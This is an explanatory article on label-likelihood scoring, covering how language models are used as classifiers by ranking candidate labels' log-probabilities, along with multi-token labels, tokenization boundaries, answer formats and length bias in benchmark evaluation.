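# Scoring language models on classification tasks by label likelihood

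## How label probabilities become a classification

Label-likelihood scoring uses a generative language model as a classifier without having it generate text. The evaluator fixes a list of candidate labels, appends each one to the prompt, and computes the probability the model assigns to the label as a continuation of the prompt. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. Researchers use the method mostly to test models, on grade-school science questions, topic labeling, commonsense puzzles and medical board exams. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, describes multiple choice as the most common kind of benchmark for models that have only been trained to predict text, and label scoring is the usual way to run it.

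The same calculation goes by several names, none of them standard. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, call it "sequence scoring". *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses "log-likelihood ranking", and evaluation software mostly lists it as "multiple choice".

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model processes and predicts text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. For any sequence of tokens, the model outputs one raw number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the model's next-token distribution. A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a token from the distribution,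 adding it to the text and running the model again.

Scoring uses the same distribution and leaves out the picking. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place. For a prompt $x$ and a label $y$ that consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

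Such products get small fast. Ten tokens at 0.1 each make one in ten billion, and a few hundred of them make a number too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. So software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, for exactly the reason that a tutorial, *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), gives. The log of a product is the sum of the logs:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

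This sum is the label's summed score. It is zero for a label with probability 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so in practice every score is negative and the label with the score closest to zero is chosen. Because a higher probability always has a higher log, ranking labels by summed score is the same as ranking them by probability.

Cross-entropy is the same quantity with the opposite sign. For a single token, it is minus the log of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. It is near zero if the model put nearly all its probability on that token and large if it put almost none there. Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights to lower the average cross-entropy per token over an enormous amount of text. A model with only this training is a base model. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and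 answer users, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind chat assistants.

A base model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a lone exam question is another exam question. One way to prevent this is to put solved examples into the prompt. The terms for this come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction, one-shot adds a single solved example, and few-shot adds several, typically between 10 and 100 in that paper. The examples show the model the task and what an answer looks like, but they don't change its weights. Gu and colleagues used five hand-picked examples per task and balanced the labels among them, since four A's and one B could bias the model toward A.

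### The procedure

For years people learned the details of label scoring from each other's code. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, complain that newcomers had little to go on beyond an appendix to the GPT-3 paper. They develop the lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that has become the common implementation, and they set out what it does. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a label of $m$ tokens, the steps are these:

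1. Write the prompt so that it ends where the label should come, for instance with "Topic:".
2. Append one candidate label. Drop the label's last token, because nobody needs a prediction for what follows it.
3. Run the model once over the joined text. The output is a table with one row per position, and each row holds the distribution for the token that comes next. The last $m$ rows are the predictions for the label's own tokens.
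4. Turn those rows into log-probabilities, and in each row read off the entry for the token that the label really has at that place.
5. Add up the $m$ numbers.
6. Do the same for every other label and take the highest sum.

One run per label is enough because the model processes all positions in parallel, and the output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Scoring $k$ labels therefore takes at most $k$ runs. One-token labels don't need separate runs, because the row for the position right after the prompt holds the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Any run that scores a longer label also gives the scores of one-token labels.

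A tokenizer may split the joined text in step 2 differently than it would split the two pieces separately. Even a one-word label may be more than one token. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-family models choose between the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES. The tokenizer splits SUPPORTS into three tokens and REFUTES into two.

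### Two texts, two labels

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the arithmetic works and how it can go wrong. An evaluator wants to sort news texts by topic. The candidate labels are "Sports", which is one token, and "Business and Finance", which is three. Text 1 is about interest rates, and text 2 is about a football match. Each prompt consists of the text followed by "Topic:".

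| Text | Candidate label | Token probabilities | Probability of the label | Summed score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, interest rates | Sports | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| 1, interest rates | Business and Finance | 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.90 | 0.0135 | −4.31 |
| 2, football match | Sports | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| 2, football match | Business and Finance | 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.90 | 0.0027 | −5.91 |

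The summed score picks "Sports" for both texts, which is right for text 2 and wrong for text 1. On text 1, the model gave "Business" a probability of 0.05, two and a half times that of "Sports". The tokens "and" and "Finance" then reduced the long label's probability by nearly three quarters, which put it below "Sports". The reduction is the same for both texts, so it has nothing to do with interest rates. It occurs because the model had no information that the evaluator's name for the category was "Business and Finance" rather than "Business" or "Business news".

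Some code instead picks the label with the lowest cross-entropy loss. If the loss is summed over the label's tokens, the choice is the same for any labels and any model, because the total loss is the summed score without its minus sign. For text 1, the total losses are 3.91 and 4.31, and the label with the lower loss also has the higher summed score.

Training code, however, usually reports the average loss per token. For text 1 the average is 3.91 for "Sports" and 4.31 / 3 = 1.44 for "Business and Finance", so the longer label is now chosen. It is also chosen for text 2, with 1.97 against 2.30, so averaging corrects the prediction for text 1 but makes the one for text 2 wrong. Ranking by perplexity gives the same result as ranking by the average, because perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Two programs that both choose "the label with the lowest loss" can therefore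 return different predictions from identical model outputs if one sums the loss and the other averages it.

The mass on the labels is the total probability the model gives to all the candidate labels. It is 0.02 + 0.0135 = 0.0335 for text 1 and 0.1027 for text 2, so on text 1 the model put more than 96% of its probability on strings outside the evaluator's list. Wiegreffe and colleagues, who proposed measuring this mass, require that no label be the beginning of another. If the list held both "Business" and "Business and Finance", the 0.05 for "Business" would already include the probability of the longer label, and the sum would count that probability twice.

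A label's share within the label set is its probability divided by the mass. "Sports" has a share of 0.02 / 0.0335, about 60%, on text 1 and about 97% on text 2. People report shares because they add up to one and look like the output of an ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier, however, assigns all its probability to the labels. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) builds one from a language model by replacing its output layer with a single learned scoring vector and training it on labelled data, so that the probabilities cover only the candidates. In label-likelihood scoring, the model also gives probability to text outside the label set, and the evaluator divides by the mass to make the shares add up to one. Dividing keeps the ranking the same but hides how small the original probabilities were.

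### One question in three formats

The topic example shows the model a text and no list of labels. For multiple-choice questions evaluators have to decide whether the prompt should list the options, and if so, whether to score the options themselves or the letters in front of them. Take a question that Gu and colleagues use, slightly reworded. In the answer-text format (also called cloze) the prompt holds the question only, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option as a continuation:

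```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
Answer:

scored: "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz"
```

In the letter format the prompt lists the options, and the evaluator scores only the letters:

```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:

scored: "A", "B", "C", "D"
```

The hybrid format keeps the list and goes back to scoring the texts:

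```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:

scored: "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz"
```

The letter format matches how people take exams, and its labels all have the same length, which is the reason *PalmX 2025*, a benchmark on Arabic and Islamic culture, gives for using it. But as Gu and colleagues point out, predicting a bare letter is unnatural for a model trained only to continue text. The answer-text format came into use with GPT-3 because the model did much better with it.

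The answer-text format cannot handle an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't list the other options. The harness used the hybrid format for MMLU, a large exam covering 57 subjects, until version 0.4.0. The choice among the three formats can change the score substantially. Sood and Savelka scored the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge and got 90% by letter and 55% by the probability of the full answer text.

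### Why evaluators score instead of generating

An alternative to label scoring is to let the model write its answer and then check it. Biderman and colleagues focus on the difficulty with this approach, which they call "the Key Problem". The same answer can be written in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. A model that writes "mostly iron, with some nickel" has answered the question about Earth's core correctly but will fail a plain string comparison with "iron". Evaluators therefore write extraction rules, which tend to favour models whose answers happen to be in the expected format. Label scoring avoids this problem by fixing the set of answers beforehand, so evaluators have no free-form text to parse.

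Label scoring needs no sampling settings, so a second run on the same model gives the same scores, apart from rounding differences between machines. It also takes little compute, with at most one pass per label, whereas generating an answer takes one pass per token.

Evaluators probably adopted label scoring mainly because it works on base models. Fine-tuning on a task teaches a model which answers are available. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention that UnifiedQA, a model with this kind of training, wrote out one of the listed options on 99.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. A base model hasn't had this training and may continue a question with text that matches none of the options, which scores zero when the evaluator grades generated text. With label scoring, the evaluator ignores anything else the model might have written and checks only which candidate it ranks highest.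 Gu and colleagues add that small models, and models early in training, give little useful signal on tasks that require generated text, mathematical reasoning or code, so multiple choice is often the only way to tell whether training is making progress.

Label-likelihood scoring has become harder to use because it needs the model's probabilities, and many companies that sell access to their models over the internet do not reveal them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a set of mathematics questions with three options each, ranks the options by log-likelihood for models with public weights but must use generated text for closed models, so the two groups' scores come from different procedures.

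The other drawback concerns models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Label scoring puts the label directly after the prompt, which leaves no room for that reasoning. According to the release notes that EleutherAI (2026) published in May, its harness now blocks the use of "thinking" mode with multiple-choice or log-likelihood tasks. Label scoring therefore measures the answer such a model gives without reasoning, which may be much worse than the answer a user gets.

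### From pronoun puzzles to evaluation software

Choosing between candidates by their probability predates large language models. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) applied it to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles that ask what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", had a language model compute the probability of each sentence, and chose the more probable one. Their best system, which combined fourteen models, solved 63.7% of the 273 puzzles, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system and 50% for guessing.

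"A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning" compares two ways of scoring a sentence after a candidate has replaced the pronoun. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence. Partial scoring uses only the probability of the words after the candidate, given everything before them. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", partial scoring compares how probable "is too big" is when "it" is replaced by "the trophy" and by "the suitcase". Partial scoring was generally better on these puzzles. Where full scoring was wrong and partial scoring was right, the error came mostly from the probability of the candidate's own words, which only full scoring includes.

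Label-likelihood scoring puts the label at the end of the prompt, so only the label's own words can be scored. Partial scoring, the better of Trinh and Le's variants, left out the candidate's own words and compared the probability of the same later words under each candidate. A candidate's length and how common it is in general therefore did not directly affect the comparison, but they do in label-likelihood scoring.

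OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), adopted the formulation and reached 70.70% on the same puzzles. It also used the idea on the Children's Book Test, where the model picks a missing word from ten choices. Each choice's score was the probability of that choice together with the rest of the sentence, and the largest model got 93.3% of the common nouns right.

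A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, made the trick a general method. The researchers put solved examples in the prompt, added the new question, and compared the likelihood of each possible completion. For most tasks, they compared likelihood per token to correct for length. For classification tasks with two classes, they gave the classes meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, and treated them as multiple-choice options, so someone had to choose the string for each class.

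Evaluation software then adopted this method. In the lm-evaluation-harness, a "multiple_choice" task ranks the answer choices by log-likelihood, according to EleutherAI's *task configuration* page. The library reports one accuracy from summed log-likelihoods and another from log-likelihoods divided by the answer's length in bytes. A preview of version 0.5.0, described in EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models*, lets the user switch a task between letter format, answer-text format and generated answers by adding a word to the command. OpenCompass compares the probabilities of the letters. Stanford's HELM instead has the model generate text and checks it against the right answer, so a model gets no credit when its most probable next token is not one of the options.

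*Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) applied four scoring rules from OpenCompass and the harness to the same models. The accuracy of the largest Llama 2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage, ranged from 64.8% to 83.8% depending on the rule. Papers and leaderboards report figures like these simply as "accuracy".

The method is in current use. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (October 2026) combines several variants in one appendix. It scores story endings per token and uses lettered options for two question-answering benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the model is right only if the one true answer scores higher than every false one.

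### From "scored highest" to "can do the task"

The procedure only identifies which candidate string the model gave the most probability after the prompt. People want to know whether the model can tell a finance story from a sports story, or knows what Earth's core consists of. Inferring this from the procedure's result requires four premises, and the two-text example casts doubt on most of them.

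- The string stands for the class. The 0.0135 for text 1 is the probability of the exact words "Business and Finance". Whatever the model gave to "Economics", "Finance" or "Markets" counts for nothing, although each would be a correct description of the text. With 96% of the probability off the list, there is room for a lot of correct description.
- The differences between scores come from the input. In the example they do so only in part. Going from the interest-rate text to the football text, the probability of "Sports" rises fivefold and that of the long label falls fivefold, so the model plainly responds to the text. The ranking does not register it. "Sports" wins both times, and on this pair of texts the procedure does no better than a classifier that prints "Sports" without reading anything.
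- The task needs the input. If a question's wrong options are clumsy, or the right one tends to be the longest, a model can score well without using the question at all. The accuracy is real in that case, but it says little about the skill in the benchmark's name.
- The ranking matches what the model would answer. "Sports" came out on top for text 1 with a probability of 0.02, and "Business" had 0.05 as the next token. A model that writes its most probable token first would therefore not have begun with "Sports". The harness can check for this, by testing whether each token of a label is the most probable one at its place, but the ordinary accuracy figure takes no account of the result.

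Label-likelihood accuracy can be too low or too high when the method's assumptions fail. An awkward label name can make a capable model score poorly, and carelessly written wrong options can make a weak model score well. The accuracy is therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound on what a model can do.

Some people also read the scores as confidence, for instance by sending every prediction with a share below 80% to a human. This requires a separate premise, that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 97% of predictions with a share of 97% are right. The four premises above don't guarantee calibration, because the ranking can be correct on every text while the scores are far too high or far too low. In the example, "Sports" wrongly gets a share of 60% on a story about interest rates, so a reader who took the share for a probability would conclude that the story is probably about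 sport.

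## Labels made of several tokens

Dataset makers name their classes for human readers, and few of these names are a single token. A tokenizer's vocabulary holds the character strings that occurred most often in the text used to build it, so common words have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. Most tokenizers also split text at spaces before they learn any tokens, so a two-word label has at least two tokens.

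*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the average number of tokens per label for eight classification datasets under four models. SST-5 is a set of sentences from film reviews, labeled with five degrees of sentiment. Its labels average 1.40 tokens under every model, because "very positive" and "very negative" have two each and the other three have one. Banking77 is a set of customer questions to a bank, labeled with 77 intents. Its labels average 3.51 tokens under Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and 3.75 under GPT-J. The counts differ between models because the models' vocabularies were built from different text and have different sizes. For example, "Computers" can be one token in one vocabulary and "Compu" plus "ters" in another.

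An evaluator who runs the scoring program separately from the model has to load that model's own tokenizer. According to *Tokenizer Alignment*, a page in the documentation for NVIDIA's evaluation software, using a different tokenizer makes the model score the wrong tokens, so the accuracy is meaningless.

The summed score handles a label of any length in principle. Suppose the labels are "neutral", "very positive" and "very negative". After the prompt, the model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.40 and "very" 0.50. After "very", it gives "positive" 0.55 and "negative" 0.45. Multiplying the probabilities of each label's tokens gives a joint probability of 0.275 for "very positive" and 0.225 for "very negative". Both include the same factor for "very", so the second token decides between them. The joint probability penalizes long labels, as the next section discusses. It also counts every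 text that begins with the label, so the 0.40 for "neutral" includes "neutral to slightly negative". Evaluators can exclude such texts by adding a line break to each label and scoring it too.

Many evaluators use simpler methods than the joint probability. They score only the label's first token, replace the label with a one-token word or a letter, or let the model write freely and match its output to the nearest label.

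### The first token only

First-token scoring needs only one model run per prompt, however many labels there are, and it is exact for one-token labels. In the invented example, "very positive" and "very negative" both score 0.50, ahead of "neutral", so the method cannot choose between them.

Scoring a label by its first token alone can be misleading even when every label starts with a different token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that earlier work on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for, used "Ab" to represent the label "Abbreviation". They object that "Ab" also begins "Ability" and "About", so its probability may have nothing to do with abbreviations.

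The objection is right in general, but "About" is probably a poor example. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured the probabilities a small Llama 3.2 model gives to two continuations of " natural language". The word " processing" got 0.788 and the fragment " processin" got 0.0000135, although every text that begins with the word also begins with the fragment. Because the word has its own token, the model's training text almost never contained it split into pieces, so the probability of the fragment's tokens leaves it out. "About" is common enough to have its own token in most vocabularies, and where it does, the probability of "Ab" excludes it. That probability does include rarer words that the tokenizer splits after "Ab", but the list of labels doesn't show which words those are.

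A label's first token can also be probable when the full label is not. The documentation of SGLang, an open-source system for running language models, gives the example of a prompt asking for a US president, with "Donald Duck" and "Millard Fillmore" as the options. "Donald" is a far more probable first token than "Millard", so first-token scoring selects "Donald Duck". The joint probability would include the very low probability of "Duck" after "Donald".

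SGLang offers first-token scoring as one of three selection methods. When one option begins with another, this method extends the shorter option with its own average log-probability so that the two can be compared over the same length. This extension doesn't apply to "very positive" and "very negative", because neither begins with the other.

### One-token substitutes

A verbalizer maps tokens to classes. For instance, the evaluator decides that the token "great" stands for "very positive" and "terrible" for "very negative", then compares only the likelihoods of those tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that earlier researchers made these replacements. Other researchers wrote labels in lower case because the tokenizer then kept each label as a single token.

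A verbalizer removes the problem of length, but it also changes what is being tested. If "great" replaces "very positive", the test is whether the model finds "great" a likelier continuation of a review than "positive" or "neutral". The five SST-5 labels form a scale on which "great" has no fixed place, so the model may well choose it for a mildly favourable review. Accuracy with substitute words and accuracy with the dataset's own labels are therefore results on different tasks, even if both are reported as SST-5. The evaluator also has to choose a word for every class, and anyone who tries ten words and reports the best result has tuned the test to the model.

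Banking77's labels have no good one-token substitutes. "Card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" are separate intents, but the obvious candidates, "arrival" and "delivery", are close to synonyms, so a person who had only those two words could not sort the questions.

Some researchers use a set of words per class. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Small Language Models for Cross-Lingual Generalized Zero-Shot Classification* that one token may not capture a class and ties the test to one language. In training they use synonyms and translations that are single tokens. At test time they add up the scores of the tokens whose internal vectors are closest to the class name's, weighted by closeness. This helps with a broad topic such as sports. It seems unlikely to separate the two card intents, because the nearest neighbours of their names would overlap.

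Another conversion keeps the full label and moves it into the question. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, asks "Does this document express" a given label, once per label, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The program checks that both are single tokens when it loads the model. The label can then be any length, but each label needs its own run. Kumar's models are diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, so one prompt could hold all the questions with a blank after each. This worked badly, and on Reuters news stories the model answered "yes" in the first blank every time. Separate prompts raised the macro-F1 from 10.9 to 38.2. Macro-F1 is the average over classes of a score that penalizes both missed and false assignments.

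A model may lean towards "yes" more for one label's question than for another's, so yes-or-no scores may not be comparable across labels. Kumar used 200 labelled examples to set the thresholds. His documents can have several labels each, so he did not need to choose just one.

Letters are the most common substitute, but the model has to connect each letter with the label it stands for, and twenty-six letters are too few for 77 intents. Models are also biased toward some letters, which a later section discusses. Numbers can cover more labels, but some tokenizers split longer numbers into several tokens.

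### Free text matched to the nearest label

The remaining method lets the model generate text freely, then uses a sentence-similarity model, which rates how close two texts are in meaning, to assign that text to the closest label. This avoids the difficulties with label tokens, but the prediction depends on a second model, whose mistakes count as the first model's. For example, "not very positive" and "very positive" share most of their words, and a similarity model may rate them as close. The method also yields no label probabilities that an evaluator could correct afterwards.

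Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared it with joint ranking, with five solved examples in each prompt. These are the macro-F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, next to the average label length:

| Dataset | Tokens per label | Joint probability | Free text, then matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1.50 | 83.8 | 80.4 |
| SST-5 | 1.40 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Yahoo | 2.90 | 61.3 | 64.3 |
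| DBpedia | 1.64 | 83.4 | 67.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 2.75 | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| TREC-50 | 2.52 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Banking77 | 3.51 | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| CLINC150 | 2.09 | 55.9 | 52.3 |

The averages are nearly equal, 54.2 for joint ranking and 53.4 for matching. Matching scores higher on three of the four datasets with the longest labels, which is consistent with the joint probability penalizing longer labels. However, matching used solved examples chosen for their similarity to the text being classified, while joint ranking used random ones, so some of matching's ten-point gain on Banking77 may come from better examples. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's correction, normalized contextual calibration, beat both on average with random examples.

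### Scores read from a single position

Joint ranking needs the model's output at every token of every label, so programs choosing among thousands of candidates often use only the output right after the prompt. *Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, ACL 2025) is the first systematic comparison of these shortcuts. It calls the task decoding-free candidate selection because the model generates no text.

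Ma and colleagues compute all their scores from the logits at the first output position. For each candidate label, they use the logit of its first token, the logit of its last token, or the average or sum of the logits of all its tokens. This sum differs from the summed score, in which the model computes the probability of "arrival" with "card" already in place. Ma and colleagues' sum uses the logit "arrival" would have as the first word, so "card arrival" and "arrival card" get the same score if they contain the same tokens. Logits also have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 10 to the sum for a two-token label and 15 for a three-token label, which can change which label scores highest.

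They tested five question sets with three to five options each and four clinical tasks with between 1,622 and 94,739 candidates, such as choosing diagnosis codes for a hospital patient. The comparison was full decoding, in which the model writes an answer and a rule looks for an option in it. On the ARC science questions, where guessing gets 25%, the accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Full decoding | First token | Last token | Average | Sum |
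|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 56 | 43 | 43 | 52 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 92 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 29 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 86 | 52 | 51 | 59 | 59 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 89 | 47 | 45 | 55 | 49 |

The base Mistral model did better with every shortcut than with decoding, because it often failed to write its answer in a usable form. Instruction tuning greatly improved the results from decoding but barely changed those from the shortcuts. On MMLU, the instruction-tuned Llama model got 59% by decoding and 26% by the sum, while guessing would get 25%.

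With very long candidate lists, the results vary by method and task. The same Llama model found 58% of the correct diagnoses by decoding, 51% by the sum and 17% by the first token. For prescriptions, it found 42% by the first token and 24% by the sum. Ma and colleagues conclude that the best shortcut depends on the model and the dataset, and accuracy on MMLU fell as the options got longer. On the clinical tasks, the shortcuts were 25 to 58 times faster than decoding, which took Mistral about seven minutes per patient for diagnoses.

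Letting the model write a few tokens before reading the logits made the results worse at first. The model opened every answer with a stock phrase, "Based on the provided information", and the scores started to recover only after about ten tokens. The first position still gave the best results.

None of the shortcuts computes the joint probability of the label's tokens, which Ma and colleagues did not test. The 33-point loss on MMLU is therefore evidence against reading whole labels from one position, but only weak evidence against label-likelihood scoring in general.

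### Ranking whole labels or decoding within them

Restricted decoding makes a model write one of the labels and nothing else. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that could not continue some label to zero, and the model picks from the remaining tokens. Many programs use it because it doesn't require scoring each label separately. Like joint ranking, it always returns a valid label, but the two methods can return different labels.

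In the invented example, joint ranking and greedy restricted decoding choose different labels. Joint ranking picks "neutral", whose probability of 0.40 is higher than the 0.275 and 0.225 of the two labels that begin with "very". Greedy restricted decoding takes the most probable allowed token at each step, so it chooses "very" (0.50) over "neutral" (0.40), and then "positive" (0.55) over the alternative (0.45). It cannot go back to "neutral" after writing "very", so it returns "very positive", which has a joint probability of 0.275.

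The better answer depends on the purpose. "Neutral" is the most probable label, but the model assigned more total probability to strong feeling, positive or negative, so "neutral" isn't obviously the better summary of the review. If "very" is the most probable token overall, an unrestricted model would also begin its answer with "very positive".

Sampling at random from the allowed tokens does not remove the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "Donald" a probability of 0.10 and "Millard" 0.002. It gives "Duck" 0.001 after "Donald" and "Fillmore" 0.95 after "Millard". The joint probabilities are 0.0001 for Donald Duck and 0.0019 for Millard Fillmore, so Millard Fillmore has 95% of the label set's total. Restricted sampling, however, picks "Donald" first 98% of the time. "Duck" is then the only token that continues a label, so the software gives it probability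 1 instead of the model's 0.001. Restricted sampling therefore wrongly favors Donald Duck, as first-token scoring does.

Beam search keeps several partial labels and extends each one, which brings the two methods closer together. If it keeps as many partial labels as there are labels, it computes the joint probability of every label and is equivalent to joint ranking.

Switching the engine that runs a model can change how a program chooses a label, and so may change its predictions, even if the code stays the same. *Selection*, a documentation page for an open-source prompting library, describes a command that picks one option from a list. With SGLang as the engine, the command scores every option and picks the one with the highest normalized log-probability. With vLLM, it decodes token by token under a mask. The library's developers call the scoring version slower but better, without giving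 measurements.

### Where the prompt ends and the label begins

Scoring also depends on how the tokenizer handles the boundary between prompt and label. Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the second word, so "Answer: D" becomes "Answer", ":" and " D". If the evaluator ends the prompt with a space and appends "D", the text is the same but the tokens are "Answer", ":", " " and "D". The model assigns separate probabilities to " D" and "D" because they are different tokens, numbered 423 and 35 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary.

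Xu and colleagues describe the general form of the problem. Developers train a model only on token sequences that the tokenizer really produces. A score is therefore trustworthy only if splitting the two parts separately gives the same tokens as splitting the joined text:

$$\text{encode}(\text{prompt}) + \text{encode}(\text{label}) = \text{encode}(\text{prompt} + \text{label})$$

One example of a failure is the prompt " natural language processin" with the continuation "g". The joined text ends in the single token " processing". When the prompt and continuation are tokenized separately, the text ends in " process", "in" and "g", and the Llama model gave "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training, " processing" had always been one token, so the pieces " process" and "in" were a sign that some other word was coming. The whole text was about 30 million times less probable with the separate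 tokenization than with the normal one.

An evaluator can run this check on every prompt and label before using the model. A prompt that ends in a space fails it under most tokenizers. According to the lm-evaluation-harness' *lm base class* documentation, spaces at a word boundary belong to the label, as in "hello" followed by " world". The library inserts that space by default, and users shouldn't add their own, according to the lm-evaluation-harness' *your first task* tutorial. The rule doesn't suit every tokenizer. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation* contains a function that tokenizes " a" and counts the tokens. The program puts a space before the label only if there is one token, as with GPT-2's tokenizer.

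Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much it matters, in the letter format, whether the space before the letter belongs to the prompt or to the letter's token. They ran 15 models with public weights, from 2.7 to 72 billion parameters, on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Each model answered every question twice, once with "Answer: " followed by a bare letter and once with "Answer:" followed by a single token containing the space and the letter. Published work uses both formats, and Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation library, switches between them from one dataset to the next.

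All 15 models scored higher when the letter's token included the space, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, with the largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. Including the space also changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space included. Gains on five other benchmarks were similar on average, but some were much larger. On one of them, Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 63.3% to 75.0%.

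One argument for the bare letter is that the model has just processed that token, because the prompt lists the options as "A.", "B." and so on, each at the start of a line with no space before it. To test this, the researchers put a space before each letter in the list, so that the spaced token matched instead. Llama 3.1 8B then got 63.3%, slightly less than with the ordinary list. Whether the answer token occurs in the list seems to matter less than whether the tokenizer would have produced it after "Answer:". The spaced token's advantage shrank to half a point, which was not significant, when the model wrote out its reasoning first. It disappeared with numbers as labels, because Llama's tokenizer separates the space from the digit and both versions end in the same token.

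In English, a prompt that ends in a complete word or a colon, with the space placed at the start of the label, nearly always passes the check. Chinese has no spaces between words, and a token can span several of them. In Qwen3's vocabulary the words for "is" and "a" form one token, 是一个, so a prompt that ends in "is" splits that token. Xu and colleagues found that between 14% and 25% of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, which has long compounds, the range was 3% to 38%. They then asked models to repeat a sentence, with the beginning of the repetition already supplied in the prompt. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 94% of the time when the supplied part ended at a token boundary, but only 15% of the time when it ended at a word boundary inside a token, and larger models did no better.

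Evaluation software can make such a merge worse. The harness moves trailing spaces from the prompt to the label and tokenizes the joined text. It then counts how many tokens the prompt has on its own, treats that many tokens at the start of the joined text as the prompt, and scores the rest as the label. This fixes stray spaces at the end of the prompt, but if the prompt's last character merges with the start of the label, the harness counts the merged token as part of the prompt and never scores that part of the label.

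For generated text, Xu and colleagues found that exact correction methods, which consider every token sequence that could spell the prompt, restored accuracy on the repetition task to 100%. A simpler method, which drops the prompt's last token and lets the model rewrite it, had mixed results. Label scoring is easier to fix because the evaluator knows the text of every label in advance. The evaluator can tokenize the prompt joined to each label, find the last token boundary in the prompt that all the tokenizations share, and score everything after it. Each score then covers the same part of the prompt plus one label, in tokens like those the model saw in training.

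## Correcting for the length of a label

A label's joint probability can't rise as the label gets longer, because each added token multiplies it by a number no greater than one. "Business and Finance" can therefore never be more probable than "Business", whatever the text is about. Among unrelated labels, longer ones only tend to be less probable, since a long label that fits the text can still be more probable than a short one that doesn't. But the tendency is strong enough to distort results. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ran Llama 3.1 without solved examples on Yahoo, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, the model heavily over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports". This effect, in which a label gains or loses because of its length rather than its meaning, is called length bias.

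One argument for leaving the summed score uncorrected is that it is the log of the probability that the model's next words are exactly the label. After text 1, the story about interest rates, the model would write "Sports" 2% of the time and "Business and Finance" 1.35% of the time. After any correction, the score is no longer the log probability of the label.

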